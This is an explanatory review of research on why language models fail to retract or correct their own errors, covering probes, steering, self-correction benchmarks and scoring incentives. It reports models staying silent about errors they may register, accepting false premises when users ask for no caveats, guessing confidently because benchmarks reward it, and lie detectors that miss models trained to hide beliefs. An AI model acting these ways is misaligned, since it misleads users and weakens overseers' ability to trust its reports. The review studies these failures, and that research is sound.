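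A probe trained to detect truth can be better at predicting the model's behaviour, because it can only read what the model has computed. For example, the probe might have learned to read an internal signal that usually accompanies a correct answer. If the model mistakenly attaches that signal to Clinton, the probe will label Clinton as correct. If the model also uses the signal to choose its next words, the probe will predict those words well.

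Ordinary uncertainty does not explain which answers the model retracts. Yang and Jia measured how widely Llama 8B spread its probability over possible words while answering, and how often it gave the same name in five attempts. Both measures predicted retraction barely better than chance (AUROCs of 0.518 and 0.533), so a model can evidently be unsure of a name without retracting it.

### Changing the belief

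A correlation between probe outputs and retraction could arise without either causing the other, so the researchers also steered the models with the vector they had derived from trivia answers. They changed activations only at the last fragment of the name, using layers 6 to 14 and a strength α of 1.2 for Llama 8B.

A push towards "wrong" made all three smaller models retract more than 70% of their answers, and a push towards "right" cut retraction to nearly zero. The effect on right answers matters as much as the effect on wrong ones, so the table below gives both for Llama 8B on Wikidata, calculated from the published recall and precision for 1,202 answers, half of them wrong. The table also includes three other experiments.

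| What the researchers did | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 3% |
| Pushed every answer towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Pushed every answer towards "right" | 1% | 0% |
| Added the word "is" after the name | 57% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned the model to give verdicts | 85% | 24% |
| Let a second probe choose the direction of the push | 74% | 18% |

The steered model retracted almost as many right answers as wrong ones. This is expected if the vector changes the model's belief, since a model should retract any answer it now believes is wrong. But it also means the experiment can't show why the unsteered model didn't retract its wrong answers. Steering strong enough to make the model retract correct answers might also override a trained tendency not to admit mistakes.

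The vector may both represent belief and directly make a negative word more likely to come next. When Yang and Jia extended the push to nearly all of Llama's layers, the model wrote "nor" after every name. When they doubled its strength in Olmo, the model often wrote "Nope". They chose milder settings that kept the text natural.

The same vector had some effect on arithmetic. The researchers took 188 maths problems that Llama 8B had got wrong and pushed its activations towards "wrong" around the first mistake. The model then solved 38% of them. In one problem, a download has to start from the beginning after a restart. The unsteered model calculated the time for the remaining 60% of the file, while the steered one wrote "60%" but then redid its calculation to account for the restart. Pushing towards "right" also led to correct answers in 18% of cases, so only about 20 percentage points of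 the improvement depended on the direction. The rest probably came from disturbing a calculation that had already gone wrong.

### How stopping early prevents a retraction

Steering also changed how much the models wrote. Without steering, Llama 8B ended its sentence immediately after the name in 74% of the Wikidata examples, which left no room for a retraction. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this rate to 0.2%, and steering towards "right" raised it to 99%. When steered towards "wrong", the model tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the conflict.

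To test whether stopping was the full explanation, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". Without any steering, this raised recall from 26% to 57%. Because these models process text in order, adding "is" couldn't change the activations at Clinton's name, or the model's momentary belief there as measured by the probe. A mistaken belief at that point therefore can't fully explain the errors that the model now retracted.

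Combining the two manipulations produced a result even harder to reconcile with the belief hypothesis. With "is" in place, the researchers pushed the activations towards "right", which had almost eliminated retraction before. The model still retracted 32% of its wrong answers and hardly any right ones, slightly better than with no intervention. Presumably it went on to describe the person and mentioned a birthplace that conflicted with the request, which the judge counted as a retraction. The relevant fact became available a few words after the point where the probe was applied.

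The wording of the request also had a large effect. Llama 8B retracted 46% of the wrong names when the request began "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended "Just name one". A different request can change the activations at the name, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with "is". Still, a model with the same stored facts, given the same wrong names, can retract them fairly often or almost never, depending on whether the user seems to want a short answer.

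Stopping early can't explain all the missing retractions. Qwen stopped straight after the name in only 0.3% of the Wikidata examples but retracted just 11% of its errors. On Celebrity, adding "is" left Llama's recall unchanged at about 14%, possibly because a description of a famous person is less likely to mention a parent than a birthplace.

Yang and Jia then traced how the push works when the model has to keep writing. To choose its next word, a model uses attention to collect information from earlier words. Attention weights determine how much it takes from each word, and value vectors contain the information it takes. They copied one or the other from a steered run into an unsteered one, a technique called patching. For Llama 8B on Wikidata, with "is" in place, copying the attention weights most affected by steering raised recall only from 57% to 59%. Copying the value vectors raised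 it to 98%, as high as full steering. So the push mainly changes the information the model takes from the name, rather than how much attention it pays to the name.

This supports the idea that the model's internal representation of "Hillary Clinton" contains some information about whether she fits the request. The result is weaker in Olmo, where steering at the usual strength had little effect once "is" followed the name, and the researchers had to raise α from 1.5 to 5. At the usual strength, steering in Olmo worked mostly by changing the next word.

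### Teaching the model to take names back

In the fine-tuning experiment, Yang and Jia added "is the correct answer" to right names and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones, then trained the models on these examples. Llama 8B's Wikidata set had 1,934 of them. On new questions of the same kind, the model's recall rose from 0.26 to 0.85, but its precision fell from 0.90 to 0.78. It now rejected most of its wrong answers, but also about a quarter of its right ones, up from 3%. On Celebrity, both measures rose, recall from 0.15 to 0.90 and precision from 0.77 to 0.90.

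These gains are too large to come from a general habit of retracting, since a model that retracted names at random would have a precision of about 0.5. The model's earlier answers to the verification questions had shown that it already knew where the politicians were born. The training seems to have taught it to use that knowledge when judging the names.

After fine-tuning, the probe readings followed the facts more closely, which Yang and Jia interpret as an improvement in the model's momentary beliefs. If the model had already recognized its errors and only failed to report them, fine-tuning should have changed what it wrote but not its internal assessment. On their interpretation, the model did lack self-knowledge when it answered, because nothing in its earlier training had required it to check. Both explanations for its failure to admit errors would then be correct, since the missing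 training incentive led to the missing self-knowledge.

The probe results may have improved for a less interesting reason. The fine-tuned model writes its verdict immediately after the name, so the activations at the end of the name may already contain preparation for the word "not". The probes predicted retraction well from the start, so once retraction followed the facts more closely, the probes would have too. Yang and Jia found that the old steering vectors still controlled the fine-tuned model's verdicts, which suggests that training reused an existing mechanism. But this doesn't show whether the model's beliefs improved first or only its verdicts did.

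In another experiment, they trained a second probe on Llama 8B's own right and wrong answers, rather than on unrelated trivia, and it told them apart with 82% accuracy. When they used this probe to decide which way to push each answer, recall rose to 0.74 and precision was 0.81, nearly as good as after fine-tuning, without any change to the model itself. So even before fine-tuning, the activations contained information about which names were wrong, but not in the form that the general truth probe detects and that normally controls retraction.

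This result doesn't establish that the model had hidden knowledge of the error. If the training examples included right names from the answer key, as the main test sets did, the probe could have scored well partly by distinguishing names the model would produce on its own from names it wouldn't. Even if this didn't inflate the 82% score, the score would show only that the model contained the information, in Agolli's sense, and the model made little use of that information until the researchers intervened.

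### What a truth probe measures

Most of the case for mistaken belief depends on the assumption that a probe measures belief, which philosophers and computer scientists have disputed since before the retraction experiments. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, because someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it doesn't presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. But researchers have complete access to the model's internal states, so they look there for something that marks statements as true or false and helps determine the model's output.

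A classifier that separates true from false statements is only a start. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained the probe on simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested it on scientific facts, a subject it hadn't seen. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

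Then they negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probe was right on only 37% to 41% of these, which is worse than guessing. On negated statements about companies, it was right 43% to 56% of the time. The researchers then added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other subject. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%.

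A probe that ignored "not" would score below chance in this way, because negating a true statement makes it false. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the probe had learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. That feature might be whether the words are related, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are with or without "not".

Hillary Clinton is also associated with New York because she represented the state in the Senate. A probe that measured association would output "true" for her name even if the model had no belief about her birthplace. Yang and Jia's probe could have this fault, because its training data paired real answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the real answers may have been more strongly associated with their questions. The weak results for uncertainty are some evidence against this. If only association mattered, we would expect the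 model to be least likely to retract the names it produced most consistently, but consistency barely predicted retraction.

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the facts. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

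Yang and Jia's evidence is strongest on use, since steering changed retraction in every model they tried. It is fairly good on uniformity, because a vector from trivia questions also worked on celebrities' parents and, to some extent, on arithmetic. They don't report a test with negated statements, so coherence is an open question. Accuracy is harder to judge, because they selected names for which each model had shown that it knew the facts, yet the probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that the model held a false belief, but a critic could use the same result as evidence that the probe wasn't measuring belief at all.

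Part of this disagreement is about the word "belief". *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, treats a belief as something a model expresses consistently across related questions, and finds that larger models are more consistent. By that definition, a model that reliably gives Chicago as Clinton's birthplace believes it, and its answer to the New York question contradicts that belief. Yang and Jia would call Chicago stored knowledge and reserve "belief" for the assessment made while answering. The definition doesn't affect whether the model had a usable sign of its error. The evidence from steering and from the word "is" is more useful for answering that question than the probe's label.

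### Newer tests of lie detectors

The second hypothesis is that models register their errors but stay silent. Researchers can test whether a probe would reveal this only when they know what a model believes and know that its words differ. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such reasoning models by training them to hide a belief. He confirmed each belief from the model's written reasoning and checked that it carried over to new tasks. He also tested models that were only prompted to lie.

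Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, four kinds of detector, two of them activation probes, improved on the prompted lies as models became more capable. But every detector that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on lies that training had produced. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers. The judge had an unfair advantage, though, because Cooney's procedure favoured beliefs that a reader could find in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

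This makes a probe output of "true" weaker evidence that the model holds a mistaken belief. If ordinary training had taught a model to suppress its errors, the probe might miss them for the same reason it missed the trained lies. There is no particular sign that this happened to Llama with politicians' birthplaces, and a model deliberately trained to deceive is an extreme case. But the probe was meant to rule out this possibility.

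von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether probes follow the facts or the character that a model is playing. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and had people review them. They then applied eight probes from earlier research. Many failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character. The researchers attribute the weakness to training data in which truth comes mixed with other properties.

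For retraction, the relevant comparison is between true and false answers from the same character. A probe can seem better than it is when it separates honest replies from role-played falsehoods, because the two come from different prompts and differ in many ways. Telling correct politicians' names from incorrect ones in answers to the same kind of request is closer to the harder, same-character comparison, and Yang and Jia's general probe also did badly at it.

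### An error that the model's activations reveal but its answer ignores

In the August 2026 experiment by Goel and colleagues, probes detected planted errors but couldn't predict wrong final answers, nearly the reverse of the pattern Yang and Jia found.

The researchers wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced an earlier answer in the model's own turn with a wrong one, for example by adding one, multiplying by ten or confusing hours with minutes. They worked out the later steps from the wrong value, as if the model had made the mistake itself, and then had the model finish the problem. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers also ran one of them, Qwen3-4B, in a mode where it reasons before answering.

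A probe trained on four of the five kinds of error could also detect the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model. But the models running without the reasoning mode expressed no doubt in any of the 258 responses the researchers examined for each. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

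This result may not support the second hypothesis, that the model registers an error and doesn't mention it, because the probe may have detected unusual text rather than wrong arithmetic. Averaging over the whole prompt gave the probe an AUROC of about 0.91 at the model's input layer, before the model had computed anything, so the corrupted text itself must have contained clues, such as an unusual number or unit. At the last word of the prompt, detection began at chance and rose by about 0.4 after a single layer, which is very little computation for checking a sum.

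The probe's failure to predict wrong answers also doesn't show that the models had no sign of whether their final answers were right. Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when a model got the clean version of a problem right and the corrupted version wrong. The models solved only 13% to 31% of the clean problems, so many problems that they couldn't solve even without a planted error were counted as non-failures. An AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53 on this measure means that the probe didn't predict which planted errors would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

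Goel and colleagues also tried using the signal to correct errors in 65 corrupted chains. Telling Qwen2.5 3B to recheck its work whenever the probe detected an error rescued no answers and spoiled none. Having it redo the previous step rescued 21 and spoiled 16. Having it write several continuations and keeping the one with the least error-like activations rescued four and spoiled one. Goel and colleagues don't claim that the models themselves use the signal. They didn't steer along it, so their experiment lacks the test that did most to make Yang and Jia's result convincing.

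We can't conclude much about reasoning models from either experiment. In Goel and colleagues' study, turning on reasoning mode lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted chains from 28% to 1%, but its replies averaged only about 90 word fragments, so many may have ended before they reached an answer. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they often write things like "Wait, no" while working and retract far more freely. Their main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering a short question with a single name. They didn't test longer answers, such as a list of 15 politicians born in New York City, where a model would write several more names before it could return to Clinton.

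## The same error attributed to the user and to the model

In Yang and Jia's experiments, the wrong name was always in the model's own turn. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* compares how models respond to the same error in their own turn and in the user's. In one version of a test item, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's reply begins "The answer is 3," after which the model can continue or stop. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message shows an activation failure.

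The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions about sums, the order of letters and which of two numbers is larger, each with an obviously wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a correct solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake and followed it through to a wrong answer. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes language models made while trying to solve them.

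Another model judges whether the tested model ends up with the right answer. Tsui then calculates the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 97.1%. A blind spot of zero means the error's placement makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

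The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many errors a model can correct. On the harder problems, Llama's blind spot was 88.9%, but Llama corrected only 18.1% of the errors even when they were attributed to the user. The score also measures correction rather than admission, since a model that replaces 3 with 2 without admitting the error gets full credit.

Across 14 models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

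| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui found a similar gap in logic puzzles, and a somewhat smaller one in two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%).

Correction rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off each corrected only one of 286. Both Qwen3 models did better on the harder maths, so difficulty can't explain their failure on the trivial questions. They may have stopped after "The answer is 3." because it looks like a complete reply. Llama 3.1 8B often stopped in the same way after a politician's name.

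### Correction words in training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from after pretraining. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However", "No" and "Hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of them, and at least 95% contained no more than one. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

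The comparison is crude, because reasoning models write much longer texts and "But" often introduces something other than a correction. Still, it fits how the models behaved. On school maths, they used nearly three times as many words such as "But" when the error was in the user's turn as when it was in their own.

Tsui tested this more directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0%, averaged over the three sets of errors. On school maths, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%, and its blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. A small part of that fall came from the model correcting fewer errors in the user's turn (55.6%, down from 65.2%). If that rate had stayed the same, the blind spot would still have fallen to 44%.

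More than 98% of the training examples came from subjects other than maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics. Tsui concludes that the error-correction passages produced a large share of the improvement, based on a comparison run on the same data with those passages removed. The remaining text still eliminated wrong options one by one, which resembles correcting a mistake, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the passages.

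This is good evidence that a small amount of training can remove most of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, because training can also fix problems that have other causes.

Results from reasoning models support the same conclusion. These models had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own turn than in the user's. DeepSeek made two of them by fine-tuning Llama models on 600,000 examples of reasoning. The blind spots of these two were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the Llama models Tsui compared them with.

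The Qwen3 models complicate this explanation. Users can switch their reasoning mode on or off without changing the model. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3% accuracy with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. The model had learned to correct itself but rarely did so unless the chat format called for reasoning. A model can therefore be trained on many corrections and still have a blind spot, if it learns to associate them with a particular setting. The stock phrase in Feng and colleagues' experiment similarly depended on an explicit marker.

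### The conversational-role direction and "Wait"

Tsui also examined how an error's placement affects the activations of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded the activations at the last fragment of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the differences. He calls the resulting vector the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it while the model processes its own error moves the activations towards what they would be if the user had made the error.

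Steering Llama along a direction that Tsui calculated from school maths problems restored some of the missing corrections. At a strength of 3, steering raised accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, still well below the 65.2% Llama reached when the error was in the user's turn. A random vector of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The same direction also raised accuracy on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%, so its effect isn't limited to school maths.

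At a strength of 5, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%. It also sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were answering a message. This shows how hard the direction is to interpret, because in Tsui's design an error in the user's turn always comes before a new turn, while an error in the model's turn leaves the model partway through a reply. The direction could represent who made the statement, whether a new reply is due, or both. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from turn position and limits his claims to "conversational role rather than authorship".

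Adding "Wait" needs no steering or training, and it cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui chose the word because several reasoning models often begin with it when they continue from an error. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the maths problems.

"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui found that it moved the activations along the conversational-role direction by an average of 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, in the same units as the steering strength. Even a strength of 1 had raised Llama's accuracy on school maths only to 3.4%, so a movement of 0.09 can't explain the effect of "Wait". Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that a word like "Wait" usually comes before a reconsideration.

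Part of the benefit may come from preventing the model from stopping, as the word "is" did in Yang and Jia's experiment. All three words that Tsui tried signal a change of course, so the results don't separate the effect of that signal from the effect of having to continue. Adding "Wait" also in effect tells the model that its answer is wrong, which is true of every answer in the benchmark. A model that reconsiders whenever it reads "Wait" would therefore score well even if it couldn't tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

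### Errors that the models made themselves

The benchmark's greatest weakness is that the tested models didn't make the errors they had to correct. Tsui inserted the errors because a model's own mistakes often come from ignorance, which would make a failure to correct them ambiguous. The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models in ordinary use fail to correct errors they could have caught.

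To see how far the result extends, Tsui collected real mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. He then showed each mistake to the model that had made it, but in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes, depending on the model and the set of mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B corrected about 14 of its 130 factual errors and 6 of its 138 errors in one set of maths problems. When Tsui excluded olympiad-style problems from another set, the three models' rates rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

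Changing the speaker therefore made no difference for about nine in ten of these errors, so the blind spot doesn't explain those failures. In many cases the model may not have known the right answer. In others it may have known it but overlooked the error regardless of who seemed to have made it.

Inserted errors are probably easier for a model to detect than its own mistakes. A model would hardly ever write "1 + 1 = 3", so it assigns that text a low probability, which may be enough to reveal the error. Its own mistakes don't stand out in this way because it assigns them a higher probability, as Kadavath and colleagues suggested.

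Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum, since the models must have had the knowledge to catch at least these errors. Even this minimum is slightly too high, because moving an answer to the user's turn also gives the model a new attempt at the problem. That attempt can succeed without any error detection, as it did in Li's experiments.

The evidence for an activation failure is strong when the model wouldn't normally make the error. For natural errors, Tsui's results show that activation failures occur, but not that they are common. The wrong names in Yang and Jia's study are better evidence that these failures are common, since models often produce such names despite having the relevant facts.

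### Turning a thought into a memory

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues tried to separate role from turn position. They tested models as agents that wrote their reasoning in blocks labelled as thoughts. The researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of these thoughts and kept only the tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong.

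In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word before making this request, either as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block of system text labelled "memory". The model was answering a new request in every condition, so it couldn't fail merely by stopping after the error.

A judge model counted a correction only if the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, nearly all with 30 problems each. In 10 of them, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase in corrections, and 9 remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B identified the claim as wrong in none of its 30 maths problems when the claim appeared only as a thought, but in 26 when it also appeared as a memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

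Samples of 30 are large enough to reveal jumps of this size but leave the exact figures uncertain. The researchers also selected problems the models had already failed, so the results don't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the error in all 57 of its trials across all conditions, although this was a small check.

The researchers tested whether repeating the claim helped simply by drawing attention to it, using Qwen2.5 72B on maths. The model identified 17% of the errors when the claim appeared once as a thought, 23% when it appeared twice as a thought, and 70% when the second copy was a memory. The last two results differ by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27 to 67). Turn position can't explain this difference, because the second copy was in the same place in both conditions.

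Another check makes it less clear that role is the explanation. When the researchers kept the claim in system text but changed its label from "memory" to a nonsense word, the rate dropped from 70% to 30%. That is no better than the 33% they got by putting the claim in square brackets with no role label. The label "retrieved" worked nearly as well as "memory", at 63%. For this model, then, the benefit of system text depended on a label that described the claim as recorded or looked up.

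The models often got the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. When the claim appeared only in its thoughts, Llama identified none of the errors but answered 70% of the problems correctly. Presenting the claim as a memory raised the rate of identified errors to 87% but didn't significantly change the accuracy of the final answers. Llama may have noticed the error and corrected it silently, which would be a failure to report it. Or it may have solved the problem again without comparing the new result with the old one, in which case it hadn't noticed an error to report.

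Chen, Su and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models haven't learned to treat one of their own thoughts as a separate claim they can name and reject. This could explain why a direct request to identify errors did so little. Even when the researchers told Qwen that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, the share of errors it identified fell from 17% to zero. But the explanation is mostly a description of the behaviour, and the researchers' attempt to find a mechanism failed. They trained a probe to predict from the model's final-layer activations whether it would identify the error. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, exactly as often as if it had always guessed the more common outcome. This result doesn't rule out a signal in the activations, because there were only 150 examples, each a list of 8,192 numbers.

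Whether these replies count as admissions is also debatable. A model that calls "the memory" wrong has corrected a statement attributed to another source, but may not have acknowledged that its own reasoning contains the same mistake.

### False claims inside a routine task

Models don't always correct errors they didn't make, either. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (May 2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues gave eight models 300 requests that rested on a false premise. One asked for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize acceptance speech for his theory of relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. When the requests stood alone, the models corrected between 80% and 99% of the premises. The researchers then added task details, such as "I am writing my graduation thesis", a length limit, or an instruction to leave out extra explanations.

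Models later accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the premises they had at first corrected. These figures overstate how often a model accepts a premise in a single try, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of each request and counted a correction as suppressed if the model fully accepted the premise in any of them. A model with an independent 10% chance of accepting a premise on each try would accept it at least once in ten tries 65% of the time.

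A separate test better indicates how often a typical request has this effect. The second column below shows how often models fully accepted the premise when the request combined all the types of added detail. Its percentages are out of all the premises, while those in the first column are out of only the premises that the model had corrected at first.

| Model | Accepted the premise at least once in up to ten versions | Accepted it with all details combined |
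|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The effect is still large for most of these models, since they accepted at most 5% of the premises when the requests had no added text. But the added text often discouraged the comment the researchers were looking for. Describing the user and the purpose of the task raised acceptance by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, while asking for no extra content raised it by 10 points and setting a length limit raised it by 9.

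More explicit instructions had a much larger effect. When users asked for text they could put directly into a paper, four models accepted between 63% and 90% of the premises. Gemini accepted 97% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats. The original requests were already for summaries, analyses and explanations, so a routine task alone doesn't stop models from correcting users. They mostly stopped doing so when users had asked them not to comment.

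Gemini accepted 15% of the premises with no length limit, 29% with a 50-word limit, and 40% with a 3,000-word limit. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a correction easily fits into 3,000 words. The model may instead take a precise specification as a sign that the user wants the task completed exactly as described.

Chen, Lin and colleagues argue that models recognise a false premise whether it stands alone or appears within a task, but withhold the correction when they are given a task. They compared activations in Qwen3.5-9B for 134 premises that the model corrected when they stood alone but accepted within a task. At the words of the false claim, the activations in the two settings had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The model's estimates of how improbable those words were also correlated closely between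 the settings (0.96).

Even if the model recognised the error in one setting, nearly identical activations in the other don't show that it recognised the error there too. The words of the claim were the same, so we would expect similar activations whether or not the model detected anything wrong. Small differences can also matter. In the relabelling study, the activations differed by a cosine distance of only about 0.02 between conditions in which Qwen2.5 72B identified 17% and 70% of the errors. A model may also recognise a false premise only after reading the whole request, by which point the activations in the two settings differed.

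The result for surprise has a similar weakness. An unusual name or an exact figure can be hard to predict even when it is correct, so surprise doesn't measure falsehood. Premises with unusual words would be more surprising in both settings, which alone would produce a high correlation. A better test would pair each false claim with a similar true one and check whether the model's activations distinguish them equally well in both settings.

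Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that, in the early layers, the model paid about 40% less attention to the false claim when it was part of a task. The model may therefore have drawn less on its knowledge, rather than recognising the error and withholding the correction. Attention to the claim rose in later layers, but they report that the activations already pointed towards accepting the premise by then.

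They also steered the model towards the activations associated with correcting, which raised its correction rate on these premises from 0 to 58%, compared with 21% for an explicit instruction to check the facts. The steering shows that the model can still correct these premises in the middle of a task, but not that it had already recognised them as false. All the premises in this test were false, so the steered model may simply have objected to more claims in general. Its accuracy on a test of academic knowledge and reasoning also fell, from 78% to 61%.

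### Corrections that readers miss

A model can recognise an error and object to it without making the objection clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven models respond to false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student mentioned the statement while asking for study resources, or a professor did so while asking for academic papers.

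The models objected to the false statement in 65% of their replies to these requests for resources and papers. When they objected, they usually called the statement something milder than false, such as an oversimplification. In 29% of all replies, they both praised or confirmed the statement and objected to it, usually in that order. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection.

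The researchers then asked 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered the ratings. Even after these refutations, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%, compared with 29% for both groups after replies with only indirect objections. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. The Chinese speakers also reported more education, so language may not explain the difference.

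These replies concern users' mistakes rather than the models' own, but they show a problem with scoring admissions as either present or absent. A judge model may count a phrase as an admission even if most readers would overlook it. The generous standard that Yang and Jia used for retractions carries this risk.

The researchers also tried beginning each reply with "Wait a minute". The models then objected to false statements more often, and in English some models objected as often as when the user had asked directly whether the statement was true. Unlike Tsui's benchmark, this test also included true statements, and some of the additional objections were to true statements.

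## Scoring and human ratings that favour confident answers

Tsui's word counts suggest that models rarely see an assistant correct itself during fine-tuning, so they may never learn to do it. A stronger version of the incentive explanation is that developers, mostly without meaning to, reward models for giving an answer and sticking to it. The reward can come from automatic scoring against an answer key or from human raters.

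### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can learn a birthday only by seeing it in its training data. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

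This accounts for the model's ignorance but not for its failure to admit it. Kalai and colleagues attribute that failure to scoring. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

answering: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

A guess therefore never has a lower expected score than "I don't know", and it has a higher one whenever there is any chance it's right. If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the guesser will rank higher. Giving models a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

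Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a false claim.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile when

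*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at a threshold of 0.9. Some exams for people work similarly, and the American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers.

Benchmark scores don't train a model directly, but they give developers a reason to prefer versions that guess. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, where the right-or-wrong score is the reward. The 2025 paper bases its claim about training on this reasoning, not on a training experiment. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

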